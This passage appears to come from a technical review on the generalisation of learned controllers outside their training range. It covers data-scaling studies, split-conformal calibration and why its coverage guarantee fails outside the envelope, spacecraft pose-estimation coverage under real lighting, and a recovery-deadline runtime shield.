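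The bound applies only to new simulators from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues list this as a limitation, since nobody can guarantee that the distribution covers a real machine. The actuator of unknown strength $b$ shows that the bias gives little information about values beyond the range. With no penalty, training on draws from $[0.5, 1.5]$ sets the gain to the mean of $b$ divided by the mean of $b^2$. With a single draw, the controller removes all the error on that draw, so its training score is perfect and the bias is largest.

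| Draws | Amount by which training understates the mean squared error | Chance of a stable loop at $b = 2.1$ | Chance of a stable loop at $b = 2.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 45% | 35% |
| 16 | 0.004 | About 66% | About 15% |
| 64 | 0.001 | About 82% | About 2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The bias disappears in the same way whatever the real actuator's strength. Enough draws guarantee success at 2.1 but failure at 2.3. Controllers trained on few draws vary widely, and some happen to have a gain low enough to cope with a very strong actuator. More draws remove that variation, so the success rate outside the envelope can fall even without the fixed penalty that caused the harm in the earlier version of this example.

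### More training environments

Several robot studies increase the number of distinct environments, which is the nearest equivalent to drawing more parameter sets. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trained a single controller to drive 25, 50, 75 or 100 simulated robot bodies. Across ten seeds, performance on new bodies rose with the number of training bodies, and on sloping ground it rose faster for a controller with memory than for the baseline.

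Results for robots that handle objects point in the same direction. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a controller for a prosthetic hand succeeded in 44.2% of grasps in unfamiliar rooms after training in two rooms, and in 57.4% after training in eight. Training on more objects also improved its grasping of unfamiliar objects, but the gains shrank beyond about 75 training objects.

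*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) increased the number of simulated environments from 100 to 10,000, and success under a changed camera perspective rose from 27% to 43%, or about eight points for each tenfold increase. At 10,000 environments, raising the number of altered views of each state from 5 to 20 lifted success from 38% to 48%. Although the extra views showed the same states, a fourfold increase in views raised success more than a tenfold increase in environments did, probably because the views varied the camera perspective, which the test also changed.

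All of these results are improvements, but they may be weak evidence about extrapolation. A friction value of 6.0 is outside a range that ends at 4.5, but the set of possible rooms has no such limit. An unfamiliar room from the same source as the training rooms is a new case from the same distribution, so by the definition used for friction it lies inside the envelope. The same holds for new robot bodies, unless their limbs are longer or heavier than any in training. Adding environments also increases variety, not just the amount of data, so the gains fit Muratore and colleagues' account of a better sample of one distribution. They do not test what happens outside that distribution.

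### More experience in the same environments

Reinforcement learning can also add experience without adding environments. Recent studies do this with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers first train such a model to imitate demonstrations, then train it further by trial and error in a simulator.

*π_RL* (2025) reports that practice raised one model's success, relative to its earlier score, by 126.7% in the training environment and by 73.9% in scenes with new backgrounds and textures. The model became much better in both, but the ratio of its score in the new scenes to its score in the training environment fell by about 23%. Reporting only that ratio would make the practice look harmful.

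The model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) was trained only in a simulator called SimplerEnv, where its success rate rose from 70.8% to 73.7%. On a separate benchmark with moving objects, which it had not trained on, its success rate went from 25.7% to 26.6%. If the test episodes were independent, it would take about 18,000 per model to distinguish a rise that small from chance. The safest reading is that performance outside the training simulator did not change.

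Neither comparison isolates the effect of the amount of data, because practice also changes the training objective from imitation to task success. A clean test would compare shorter and longer practice under the same objective.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to that design, though its networks predict the values of mathematical functions and are not controllers. Training drew fresh examples at every step, so longer training meant more distinct data from the same distribution. The error inside the distribution fell and then levelled off. The paper concludes that longer training is unlikely to change behaviour outside the distribution either, but this is an inference from the error inside it. In the actuator example with a penalty, however, the stability limit kept moving inwards between 64 and 256 draws while the inside error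 hardly changed.

### More demonstrations

The best evidence from real robots comes from experiments with human demonstrations. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a review, describes one that used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. The experimenters fixed the number of training pairs, each an environment and an object, and increased the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Adding pairs continued to improve performance, and training on 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each gave about 90% success with new environments and objects. The total number of demonstrations predicted performance only loosely (correlations of −0.62 and −0.79 on the two tasks).

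In this case, adding more data without more variety led to a plateau, and the review describes no decline after it. *Teach and Grow* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature on robot scaling that diverse data is often more useful than repeated samples of one condition.

The reverse experiments keep the amount of data fixed and vary the number of sources, and they show that more sources can improve performance. HubEgo-100K cites one in which robots were trained on the same number of samples from 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and at 104 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. *EgoVerse* (2026) kept the data at two hours and increased the number of people who recorded it. Prediction error on new people fell steadily for folding clothes but less reliably for placing a cup on a saucer.

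Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, increased the number of real demonstrations from 50 to 100 for each of three tasks. They tested with a different tablecloth and background, dim light from one side, and the objects in new positions. Average success under these conditions rose by 2.2 percentage points, or two more successes in 90 trials. Chance could produce a difference of up to about 15 points in either direction, so the result rules out a large gain but not a moderate fall.

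Other evidence is more favourable to adding data. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) tested a policy meant to run on unfamiliar robot arms without retraining. The paper varied the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200 and, in a separate sweep, the amount of random variation in their paths. The policy's success at a coffee-making task rose with both.

The best level of variety can also depend on the amount of data. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), success rose and then fell as the demonstrated movements became more varied. Too little variety left the robot unprepared for new starting positions, and too much gave it conflicting examples for the same situation. The best level was lower with more demonstrations, because a larger set already covered more starting positions but the conflicts remained.

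Performance can also drop with more data when the test conditions are close to the training conditions. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. For many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of training episodes, and for some it fell. Those tests appear to use the training conditions, so the drops cannot count as extrapolation failures. An experimenter who finds that more data lowers performance outside the training range should therefore check whether it also lowers performance inside it.

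When training stops can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy with 16 tables and 16 objects and tested it on new tables, objects and containers. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports their average success rate outside the training range as roughly 0.55 for imitation and 0.75 for reinforcement learning. When the 2026 team repeated the training, a policy trained on 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early beat the published imitation result.

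### Larger samples in supervised learning

Supervised learning allows much cleaner tests, because experimenters can train on nested subsets of one data set and keep the outside test fixed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tries to explain why inside and outside accuracy usually rise together. In one of its examples, however, data from a broader distribution improved outside accuracy while reducing inside accuracy.

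Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, increased training sets from 10,000 examples to up to about ten million on eight practical prediction tasks, with ten seeds per model. Most of the outside tests used data from later dates than the training data. More data usually helped. For example, the error of a standard method built from decision trees fell from 0.4893 to 0.4769, or 2.5%, on predicting cooking times, while the spread between seeds was about 0.0001.

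The results were different when Rubachev and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by performance inside the training range. With small training sets, this made little difference. From about a million examples, however, neural networks on several tasks kept improving inside the range while getting worse outside it, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Tree-based models showed a milder form of the same tendency. When the team instead chose settings using data that resembled the outside test data, performance outside the range generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew.

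The same study includes a large sweep in which every network made 100,000 updates, regardless of training-set size. Selection in this sweep used data resembling that outside the training range, and more training data still improved performance outside the range. This separates the benefit of more data from that of longer training. The runs in which more data did harm were less tightly controlled, since each training-set size had its own tuned settings and stopping point.

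The largest drop in performance outside the training range comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They removed every compound containing a given element from the training set and tested the models on those compounds. The table shows one neural network's results as its training set grew. In each case, its error fell on held-out compounds without the removed element.

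| Left out of training | Database | Error on the compounds left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | Materials Project | Rose from 100 to 100,000 examples |
| Hydrogen | Materials Project | Fell, then rose |
| Hydrogen | OQMD, about ten times larger | Rose fivefold from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples |
| Structures with five or more elements | Both | Fell throughout |

A fivefold increase is far too large to be noise, so the model did get worse outside its training range. When it was trained on 1% of the available data, its errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero, but with more data they spread out and the model systematically overestimated the energies.

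Li and colleagues attribute the differences to where the test compounds lie in the model's internal representation. About 92% of the structures with five or more elements fell in regions that the training data covered well, so predicting them was interpolation despite the name of the test. When oxygen was missing from training, 87% of oxygen compounds fell outside the covered region. Most of the more than 700 tests were interpolation in this sense. More data was harmful only in some of the few that were not, and it brought a marginal improvement in others.

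Data volume may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues trained this network for 25 passes through the data at every dataset size, so a hundred times more examples also meant a hundred times more updates. In separate runs on a fixed training set, the error on fluorine compounds fell at first, then rose as training continued. Li and colleagues also tuned the models' settings on data from inside the range, a practice that was associated with harm in Rubachev and colleagues' tests.

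*Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) shows the effect of training longer on the same data. A network trained to reconstruct brain scans was tested on knee scans. After the fifteenth pass through the data, the knee results got worse while the brain results continued to improve slightly. Training on a more diverse collection of scans improved performance outside the training distribution without reducing it inside.

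*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports a similar fall for models that read images and text. Supervised training on a card game with black suits lowered success with red suits from 23.6% to 13.7%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2%. Because the outcome depended on the training method, the result shows that further training on data from inside the range can reduce success outside it, but not that a larger data set would.

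Data from a different distribution can also help at first and then harm. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) mixed samples from a target distribution with samples from another one. In many examples, a few of the other samples reduced error on the target, but beyond some number they increased it. Robot engineers also have to decide how much outside data to use when they combine a few real demonstrations with many simulated ones. Chen and colleagues gave simulated and real data equal weight in training, regardless of how much there was of each, which keeps a large simulated set from dominating a small real one.

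### Which of these conditions apply to controllers

Adding data from inside the training range can worsen performance outside it, but usually performance improves or levels off. The clear drops occur when the test lies truly outside the data and performance inside the range guides training. Both conditions are common in control, because an actuator gain beyond the training range is outside the data by definition, and engineers normally pick the saved version of a controller with the best return inside the range. If Shojaei did this too, the reported drop would fit the pattern in Rubachev and colleagues' tests.

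The effect of more data also depends on the type of change. Hydrogen compounds follow a different relationship between chemistry and energy than the one the model learned, so fitting other compounds more closely made its predictions for hydrogen compounds worse. A reversed actuator resembles this case because the right command changes sign, but a slightly heavier payload probably does not, because the right command changes gradually.

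The sizes of these effects in prediction models do not carry over to controllers. A controller's error, unlike a prediction model's, changes the machine's next state. Feedback may correct a large error in the estimated payload, but a small error in a gain can push the loop past its stability limit. A fivefold rise in prediction error is therefore not enough to determine how many more recoveries a spacecraft would fail.

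Simulation makes the most promising remedy easy to apply. Engineers can sample a few parameter sets from outside the training range and use them only to choose training settings and decide when to stop. They then need different parameter sets from outside the range for an unbiased final test.

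## How split-conformal calibration works, and why its guarantee stops at the envelope

Split-conformal calibration uses a trained controller's errors on held-out cases to bound its error on the next case. It makes no assumption about how the controller works or how its errors are distributed, so it suits neural networks that nobody can analyse directly. But it assumes that the next case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a parameter outside the training envelope breaks that assumption.

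### From held-out runs to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the controller, or a model that predicts the machine's behaviour, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each case, such as a prediction error or a recovery time. A higher score means a worse result.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.

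That score is the bound, and a new case should exceed it with probability at most $\alpha$. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so if the 90th shortest recovery time is 40 seconds, the 90% bound is 40 seconds. When $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$th score and the bound is infinite. A finite 90% bound therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, and a finite 99% bound needs at least 99.

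The calibration cases must be separate from the training data because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a bound computed from the training scores would probably be too low for new cases.

For a controller, one case usually has to be a whole run, because successive moments within a run depend on each other. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) calibrate a learned model of a machine's motion and give each run a single score, the largest of its weighted prediction errors. A bound on that score covers every step of the run at once.

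### Why the bound holds

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof, which uses only the order of the scores. The calibration scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the new score is $s_{n+1}$, and we assume for simplicity that no two are equal. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, swapping any two leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest.

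The new score is within the bound exactly when it ranks among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Therefore

$$P(s_{n+1} \le \text{bound}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration cases, the probability is 90/100, or exactly 90%. Equal scores can only raise it. The result holds for both good and bad controllers, but a bad controller gets a higher bound.

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. A simulation can easily meet this condition by drawing calibration and test parameters from the same ranges. Runs on a real machine are exchangeable with the simulated runs only if the machine's parameters behave like another draw from those ranges and the simulator reproduces the machine's motion correctly.

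The guarantee also requires the controller to stay the same. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show why with a machine at position $x$ that must keep $x \ge 0$. Its model predicts that the velocity equals the command $u$, but the true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, so the model has the actuator's direction wrong. In the calibration runs, a simple controller always issues the same negative command, which moves the machine away from the boundary. The model's errors in these runs give a bound $r$.

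A new controller then uses $r$ as its safety margin. At the boundary it issues a command of at least $r$ to move the machine inwards, but the machine moves outwards. The model's error there is at least $2r$, twice the calibrated bound. No physical parameter has changed since calibration, but the new controller produces different motion. A controller retrained on more data therefore also needs new calibration runs.

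### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over the cases that the calibration distribution produces, so coverage can differ greatly between parameter values. In the example of the actuator with unknown strength $b$, the gain is fixed at 0.923, $b$ is drawn uniformly from $[0.5, 1.5]$, and the score is the number of steps until the error falls below 5% of its starting value.

Inside the envelope, recovery takes between one and five steps. About 93% of actuators recover within four steps and 80% within three, so with plenty of calibration data the 90% bound is four steps. Coverage is 100% for actuators with $b$ above 0.571 and zero for weaker ones, which all take five steps.

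One remedy is to calibrate each group of cases separately. If an engineer puts actuators with $b$ below 0.6 in one group and the rest in another, the first group gets a bound of five steps and the second keeps four. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, but needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite bound. Only about ten of 99 calibration actuators would fall in the first group, and one calibration set in three would have fewer than nine. Angelopoulos and colleagues adopt the convention that a group with no calibration cases gets an infinite bound.

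Shrinking the groups does not eventually produce a guarantee for each value of a continuous parameter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee, valid for every possible distribution, must return an infinite bound at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. A finite sample almost never contains the exact value, so the machine could behave completely differently there without any sign of it in the data. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives group guarantees that hold for most calibration sets. These weaken as a group becomes rarer and guarantee nothing when its probability is zero, as it is for any group outside the envelope.

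The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. For independent cases without ties, true coverage with 99 calibration cases has a standard deviation of three percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to one point. More calibration data from inside the envelope therefore brings coverage closer to 90% inside it, but not outside it.

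### What changes outside the envelope

The bound stays fixed when the parameter moves outside the envelope, but the scores change. In the actuator example, the bound is four steps. An actuator with $b = 1.55$, just outside the envelope, recovers in four steps, so coverage at that value is 100%, higher than the average inside. At $b = 1.7$, recovery takes six steps and coverage is zero. The calibration procedure can't distinguish these two cases because it uses no data from either.

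Some versions adjust the bound for each case, dividing each error by a second model's estimate of the case's difficulty. This helps if the estimate rises with the real difficulty. But if the second model was trained on data from the same envelope, its estimates outside that envelope are also extrapolations.

How much coverage can fall depends on how far the scores move. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) writes coverage on familiar and unfamiliar cases in the same form, with the same calibration scores and a different distribution for the new score. Let $F_{\text{in}}(q)$ and $F_{\text{out}}(q)$ be the shares of inside and outside scores that are at most $q$. For a bound of $q$, the lost coverage is $F_{\text{in}}(q) - F_{\text{out}}(q)$, which cannot exceed the largest difference between the two functions:

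$$\text{coverage outside} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \max_q \big| F_{\text{in}}(q) - F_{\text{out}}(q) \big|.$$

Statisticians call this largest difference (strictly, the supremum) the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The formula assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration set.

A more common bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of scores. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a version in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that also allows cases to depend on one another. Total variation is never smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance because it compares all sets of scores, not only those below a threshold. In an example from *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), the total variation bound on lost coverage approaches 2, which is useless because coverage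 cannot fall by more than 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound in the same example is tight enough to construct an interval with 90% coverage.

These distances compare scores rather than parameters, which matters because parameters inside and outside the envelope never overlap. The total variation distance between their distributions is therefore always 1, and a bound based on it would allow coverage to fall to zero. The scores may still overlap almost completely, for instance if the parameter hardly affects recovery.

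Even the distance between the score distributions gives only an upper limit on the loss of coverage. At $b = 1.55$ the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.80, so the formula guarantees only 10% coverage, but actual coverage is 100%. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. Estimating either distance requires scores from outside the envelope, and an engineer who has those scores can measure coverage directly.

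### Why reweighting needs overlap

If the new conditions occur in the calibration data but in different proportions, there is a remedy. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, gives more influence to calibration cases that are common in the new conditions. For a parameter setting $\mu$, the weight is the ratio of its density in use to its density in calibration:

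$$w(\mu) = \frac{\rho_{\text{use}}(\mu)}{\rho_{\text{cal}}(\mu)}.$$

Each calibration score $s_i$ then receives a share of the total weight, and the new case's own share goes to an imaginary infinite score:

$$p_i = \frac{w(\mu_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(\mu_j) + w(\mu_{n+1})}, \qquad p_\infty = \frac{w(\mu_{n+1})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(\mu_j) + w(\mu_{n+1})}.$$

The bound is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1 - \alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary procedure.

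Suppose the actuators in use are worn, with $b$ spread uniformly over $[0.5, 0.75]$, while calibration still covers $[0.5, 1.5]$. The ordinary four-step bound covers only 72% of these actuators. Weighting assigns a weight of 4 to the calibration cases in that quarter of the range and zero to the others, and the bound nearly always rises to five steps, which covers all of the worn actuators. However, this leaves a smaller sample, because only about 25 of the 99 calibration cases have nonzero weight. In Tibshirani and colleagues' test on noise from aircraft wing sections, weighting raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, against a target of 90%.

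The method assumes that only the mix of parameters changes between calibration and use, while the distribution of scores for any one setting stays the same. Weighting simulated runs therefore cannot correct a simulator that gets the motion wrong. The engineer must also know or estimate the density ratio, which is difficult for faults that have not happened yet.

More fundamentally, the guarantee requires that any set of parameters that can occur in use have a positive probability in calibration, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) and other work on the method call absolute continuity. Outside the envelope, $\rho_{\text{cal}}(\mu)$ is zero, so the weight requires division by zero and is undefined.

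Giving the outside region a tiny calibration density does not help. As that density shrinks, $w(\mu_{n+1})$ grows without limit and $p_\infty$ approaches 1. Once $p_\infty$ exceeds $\alpha$, the calibration scores hold less than $1 - \alpha$ of the weight, and the bound on recovery time becomes infinite, which covers every case but gives an engineer no information.

Thin overlap already causes this problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a density ratio of about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere, so the region holds roughly one in 2,000 calibration cases but one in 100 cases in use. A set of 99 calibration cases would most likely include none from the region. A new case there would then put $21/(98 + 21)$, or 18%, of the weight on the infinite score, so it would have no finite 90% bound. About 190 calibration cases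 would make the bound finite, but it would still rest entirely on scores from outside the region.

If only a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases in use falls outside the envelope, a stricter bound inside can make up for them. Even if none of the outside cases is covered, overall coverage is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the coverage inside. With 5% of cases outside, a 95% bound for the inside cases guarantees slightly more than 90% overall. With more than 10% outside, even perfect coverage inside is not enough to guarantee 90%. This approach works for a fleet of machines that rarely leaves the envelope, but not for a single spacecraft with an unfamiliar fault, because every case is then outside.

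### Using calibration to measure a cliff

An engineer can still use calibration to describe an extrapolation failure after the fact, but only with runs from outside the training range that have known parameter values and recorded results. A simulator can generate as many of these runs as needed.

A coverage curve shows how often the bound holds outside the envelope. The engineer keeps the bound calibrated inside the envelope, runs the controller at increasing distances outside it, and plots the share of runs that stay within the bound. A second measure, the inflation factor, is the number by which the bound must be multiplied to restore 90% coverage at a given parameter value. To find it, the engineer calibrates a separate bound on runs at that value and divides it by the original. With 99 runs per value, the standard error of a measured coverage near 90% is about three percentage points.

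The actuator example gives these values for the four-step bound:

| Actuator strength $b$ | Steps to recover | Coverage | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (edge of the envelope) | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.55 | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 1.7 | 6 | 0% | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 8 | 0% | 2 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 0% | 2.75 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 0% | 4.5 |
| 2.1 | 48 | 0% | 12 |
| 2.2 | Never | 0% | Infinite |

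Coverage collapses just below $b = 1.6$, where recovery takes only one step longer. The sharp failure in performance comes at $b = 2.17$, where the loop becomes unstable, but coverage is already zero by then. The inflation factor does show this failure, rising slowly at first and then without limit as $b$ approaches 2.17. On the weak side, the factor reaches 3.75 at $b = 0.2$ and stays finite for every positive $b$, so performance there declines without a sharp failure. Noise and varied starting positions would make a real coverage curve fall less abruptly.

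Coverage and the inflation factor, like the gap between inside and outside success rates, can be misleading as a way to compare controllers trained on different amounts of data. Suppose more training data lowers the bound inside the envelope from four steps to three, but a fault outside it still takes four steps. Coverage of that fault drops from 100% to zero and its inflation factor rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the controller trained on more data handles it as well as the other.

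When the score is a recovery time, as in Shojaei's certificate on recovery deadlines, a run that never recovers has an infinite score. If 33 of 99 runs outside the envelope never recover, every score from the 67th smallest upwards is infinite, including the 90th, which sets the 90% bound. No finite 90% bound on recovery time then exists, and the highest coverage with a finite bound is 66%. The spacecraft controller would be in about this position, since its reported recovery rate outside its envelope is 57–67%.

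Leaving the failed runs out of the calibration set would give a finite bound, but only on the recovery time of runs that do recover, and an operator with a new fault does not know in advance whether the run will recover. If a simulation stops at a time limit, a run still in progress might have recovered later. Giving that run an infinite score keeps the bound valid, while recording the limit as its recovery time could make the bound too low.

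## Measured conformal coverage under changed conditions, and attempts to extend the bound

In the actuator example, coverage fell from 100% to zero between two neighbouring parameter values. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, found a drop almost as large on real photographs of a model spacecraft. Dolgov studied pose estimation, which means working out another spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. A pose estimator is not a controller, since it issues no commands, but a spacecraft may steer by its output. Dolgov also reports errors, bounds and coverage for the same networks on simulated and real images.

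### Spacecraft images under real light

The networks learned from computer-generated images in a benchmark called SPEED+. Dolgov set a 90% bound using 1,000 more generated images, then measured coverage on another 1,000 and on two sets of photographs. The "lightbox" set has 6,740 photographs taken in soft light, similar to sunlight reflected from the Earth. The "sunlamp" set has 2,791 taken in a harsh, direct beam. Distances to the spacecraft were similar in all sets, so the images differed mainly in appearance. Real foil and metal produce glare and hard shadows that the rendering program does not reproduce.

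The nonconformity score for orientation is the angle between the estimated and true orientations. It cannot exceed 3.14 radians, and random guesses average 2.21 radians. The ranges below cover three training seeds.

| Version of the estimator | 90% bound (radians) | Mean error, sunlamp (radians) | Coverage, generated images | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layers trained on 4,000 images | 2.57–2.71 | 2.06 | 88.5–91.9% | 77.0–83.2% | 71.0–77.7% |
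| Output layers trained on 28,000 images | 2.16–2.35 | 1.99 | 88.7–91.8% | 63.6–72.2% | 53.4–64.5% |
| Deeper layers also trained, 28,000 images | 0.46–0.54 | 1.53 | 88.8–89.7% | 21.5–26.7% | 9.0–12.9% |
| The same, with randomised lighting | 0.48–0.58 | 1.47 | 91.1–91.4% | 32.6–38.0% | 12.6–15.4% |

Coverage stayed close to 90% on generated images but fell on photographs for every version. The test sets are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

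The first two rows show that with seven times as many generated images, the mean error under the sunlamp fell slightly, but coverage also fell, from 71–78% to 53–65%. The extra data improved the estimator much more on generated images than on photographs, so the bound shrank more than the real errors did, as in the earlier example, where the recovery bound fell from four steps to three.

Part of the coverage in those two rows is also due to chance. A random guess would fall within a bound of 2.57–2.71 radians 65–73% of the time, and within a bound of 2.16–2.35 radians 42–52% of the time. Compared with guessing, the estimator trained on more data did better, despite its lower coverage.

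Inflation factors on the photographs ranged from 1.2 to 13. The low values came from estimators whose bounds were already too wide to be useful. For the version in the third row, the orientation bound had to grow 5.2 to 6.1 times under the sunlamp, to about 2.8 radians. A bound that wide allows 78% of all possible orientations, and the factor could not have been much larger because no angle exceeds 3.14 radians. The position bound, which has no such limit, had to grow 11 to 13 times, from about 0.4 metres to between 4 and 5 metres, although the average target in the training images was only about 6 metres away.

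Average coverage also does not show where a bound fails. For the same version, the position bound covered 58.4% of the nearest fifth of sunlamp targets but 0.1% of the farthest fifth. On generated images, it covered 92.9% of the nearest fifth and 80.9% of the farthest.

Dolgov tried two remedies. The first randomised brightness, contrast, blur and artificial glare during training (last row of the table). This reduced the error on every seed in the lightbox, but under the sunlamp the change was no larger than the variation between seeds. The randomised images resembled soft light more than a direct beam, so they did not extend the training range far enough towards the sunlamp conditions. The second remedy recalculated some of the network's internal averages from unlabelled photographs. This lowered the sunlamp error by 0.16 radians on average, but coverage reached only 11–20% because the bound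 was still calculated from generated images.

### How the choice of score can protect a bound

A bound can still hold after some changes if the score doesn't depend on what changed. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for reachability analysis, which computes a set of states that should contain a machine's whole path. Engineers often record data with one controller and then want to check another, which moves the machine differently.

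One option is to calibrate directly on the recorded states, but these depend on where the machine started and what the controller did. Huang and colleagues instead fit a linear model and calibrate its prediction errors. Suppose the machine follows $x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k)$, where $w$ is random noise, and the fitted model uses $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$. The model predicts the path from the true starting state and the actual commands. Its error $e(k)$ then satisfies

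$$e(k+1) = \tilde A\,e(k) + w(k) + (A - \tilde A)\,x(k) + (B - \tilde B)\,u(k).$$

Starting states and commands affect the error only through the last two terms, which are zero if the model is exact. In that case, the scores remain exchangeable even if the new controller moves the machine along different paths.

In simulations of a linear system with five state variables and a nonlinear one with two, the method's average coverage stayed above 99% when the starting states and controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The method's coverage was so high partly because its sets allow for every permitted starting state and command, and any one controller uses only some of them.

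The method also accounts for chance variation between calibration sets. With 100 calibration runs and a nominal level of 95%, ordinary split-conformal calibration has true coverage below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. Huang and colleagues use a higher calibration score as the bound, so that coverage reaches the nominal level with a chosen confidence. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 calibration runs.

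Neither feature protects against a changed physical parameter. A heavier payload or a weaker actuator changes $A$ or $B$, and the last two terms grow by an amount that was not present in the calibration data. For the actuator of unknown strength $b$, a model fitted at $b = 1$ has an error of $(b-1)\,u$ after one step. For a given command, that error is 2.6 times as large at $b = 2.3$ as at $b = 1.5$. The reachability result therefore supports using a bound with a new controller on the same machine if the model is accurate, but not on a machine with a new fault.

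### A deadline for recovery

The controller on Shojaei's spacecraft needs time to work out what has failed. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) describe a common safeguard, the simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller and a trusted one takes over if the first violates a safety property. Shojaei's runtime shield enforces nine such properties, written in a formal language for conditions over time. The program Kind 2 checked the soundness of the shield's predictor, which forecasts violations.

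A latching shield that switches at the first sign of trouble may permanently stop an adaptive controller before the controller has identified the fault. To avoid this, Shojaei combines the shield with a recovery-deadline certificate and "adaptation-aware engagement". This presumably means that the shield waits until a calibrated deadline and takes over if the controller has not recovered by then.

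The deadline $D$ is a split-conformal bound on recovery time, so recovery from a new fault exchangeable with those in calibration should take longer than $D$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This limits how often the shield interrupts the controller, but not how far the spacecraft drifts before the deadline. Shojaei reports that the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous while the shield caught failures to recover. If that figure is a share of runs, it is roughly what to expect from a controller that recovers from 94–98% of faults inside its envelope.

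The probability statement does not apply to faults outside the calibration distribution, but the timer still works. A shield that takes over at time $D$ will do so after any unrecovered fault, as long as it can tell whether the craft has recovered. Only the claim that interruptions will be rare depends on exchangeability. With the 57–67% recovery rate reported outside the envelope, the shield would have to take over in at least a third of runs, even with a very long deadline.

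The actuator example shows both kinds of drawback. The gain is 0.923 and the 90% deadline is four steps, as in calibration from inside the envelope.

| Actuator strength $b$ | Without a shield | Error at the deadline, relative to the start | Result of the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Recovers in 15 steps | 44% | Unnecessary interruption |
| 1.8 | Recovers in 8 steps | 19% | Unnecessary interruption |
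| 2.1 | Recovers in 48 steps | 78% | Interrupts a very slow recovery |
| 2.3 | Never recovers | 159% | Stops a slow divergence |
| −1.0 | Never recovers | 1,368% | Stops a fast divergence, perhaps too late |

Raising the confidence that the shield won't interrupt a good controller makes the last case worse, because it also leaves a bad controller in control for longer. At 99% confidence the deadline is five steps, and by then the reversed actuator has increased the error to 26 times its starting value. Whether the machine can tolerate that delay depends on its physics and can't be determined from recovery times measured in calibration. The trusted controller may also have to steer with the same faulty actuator, so it needs to be tested separately with that fault.

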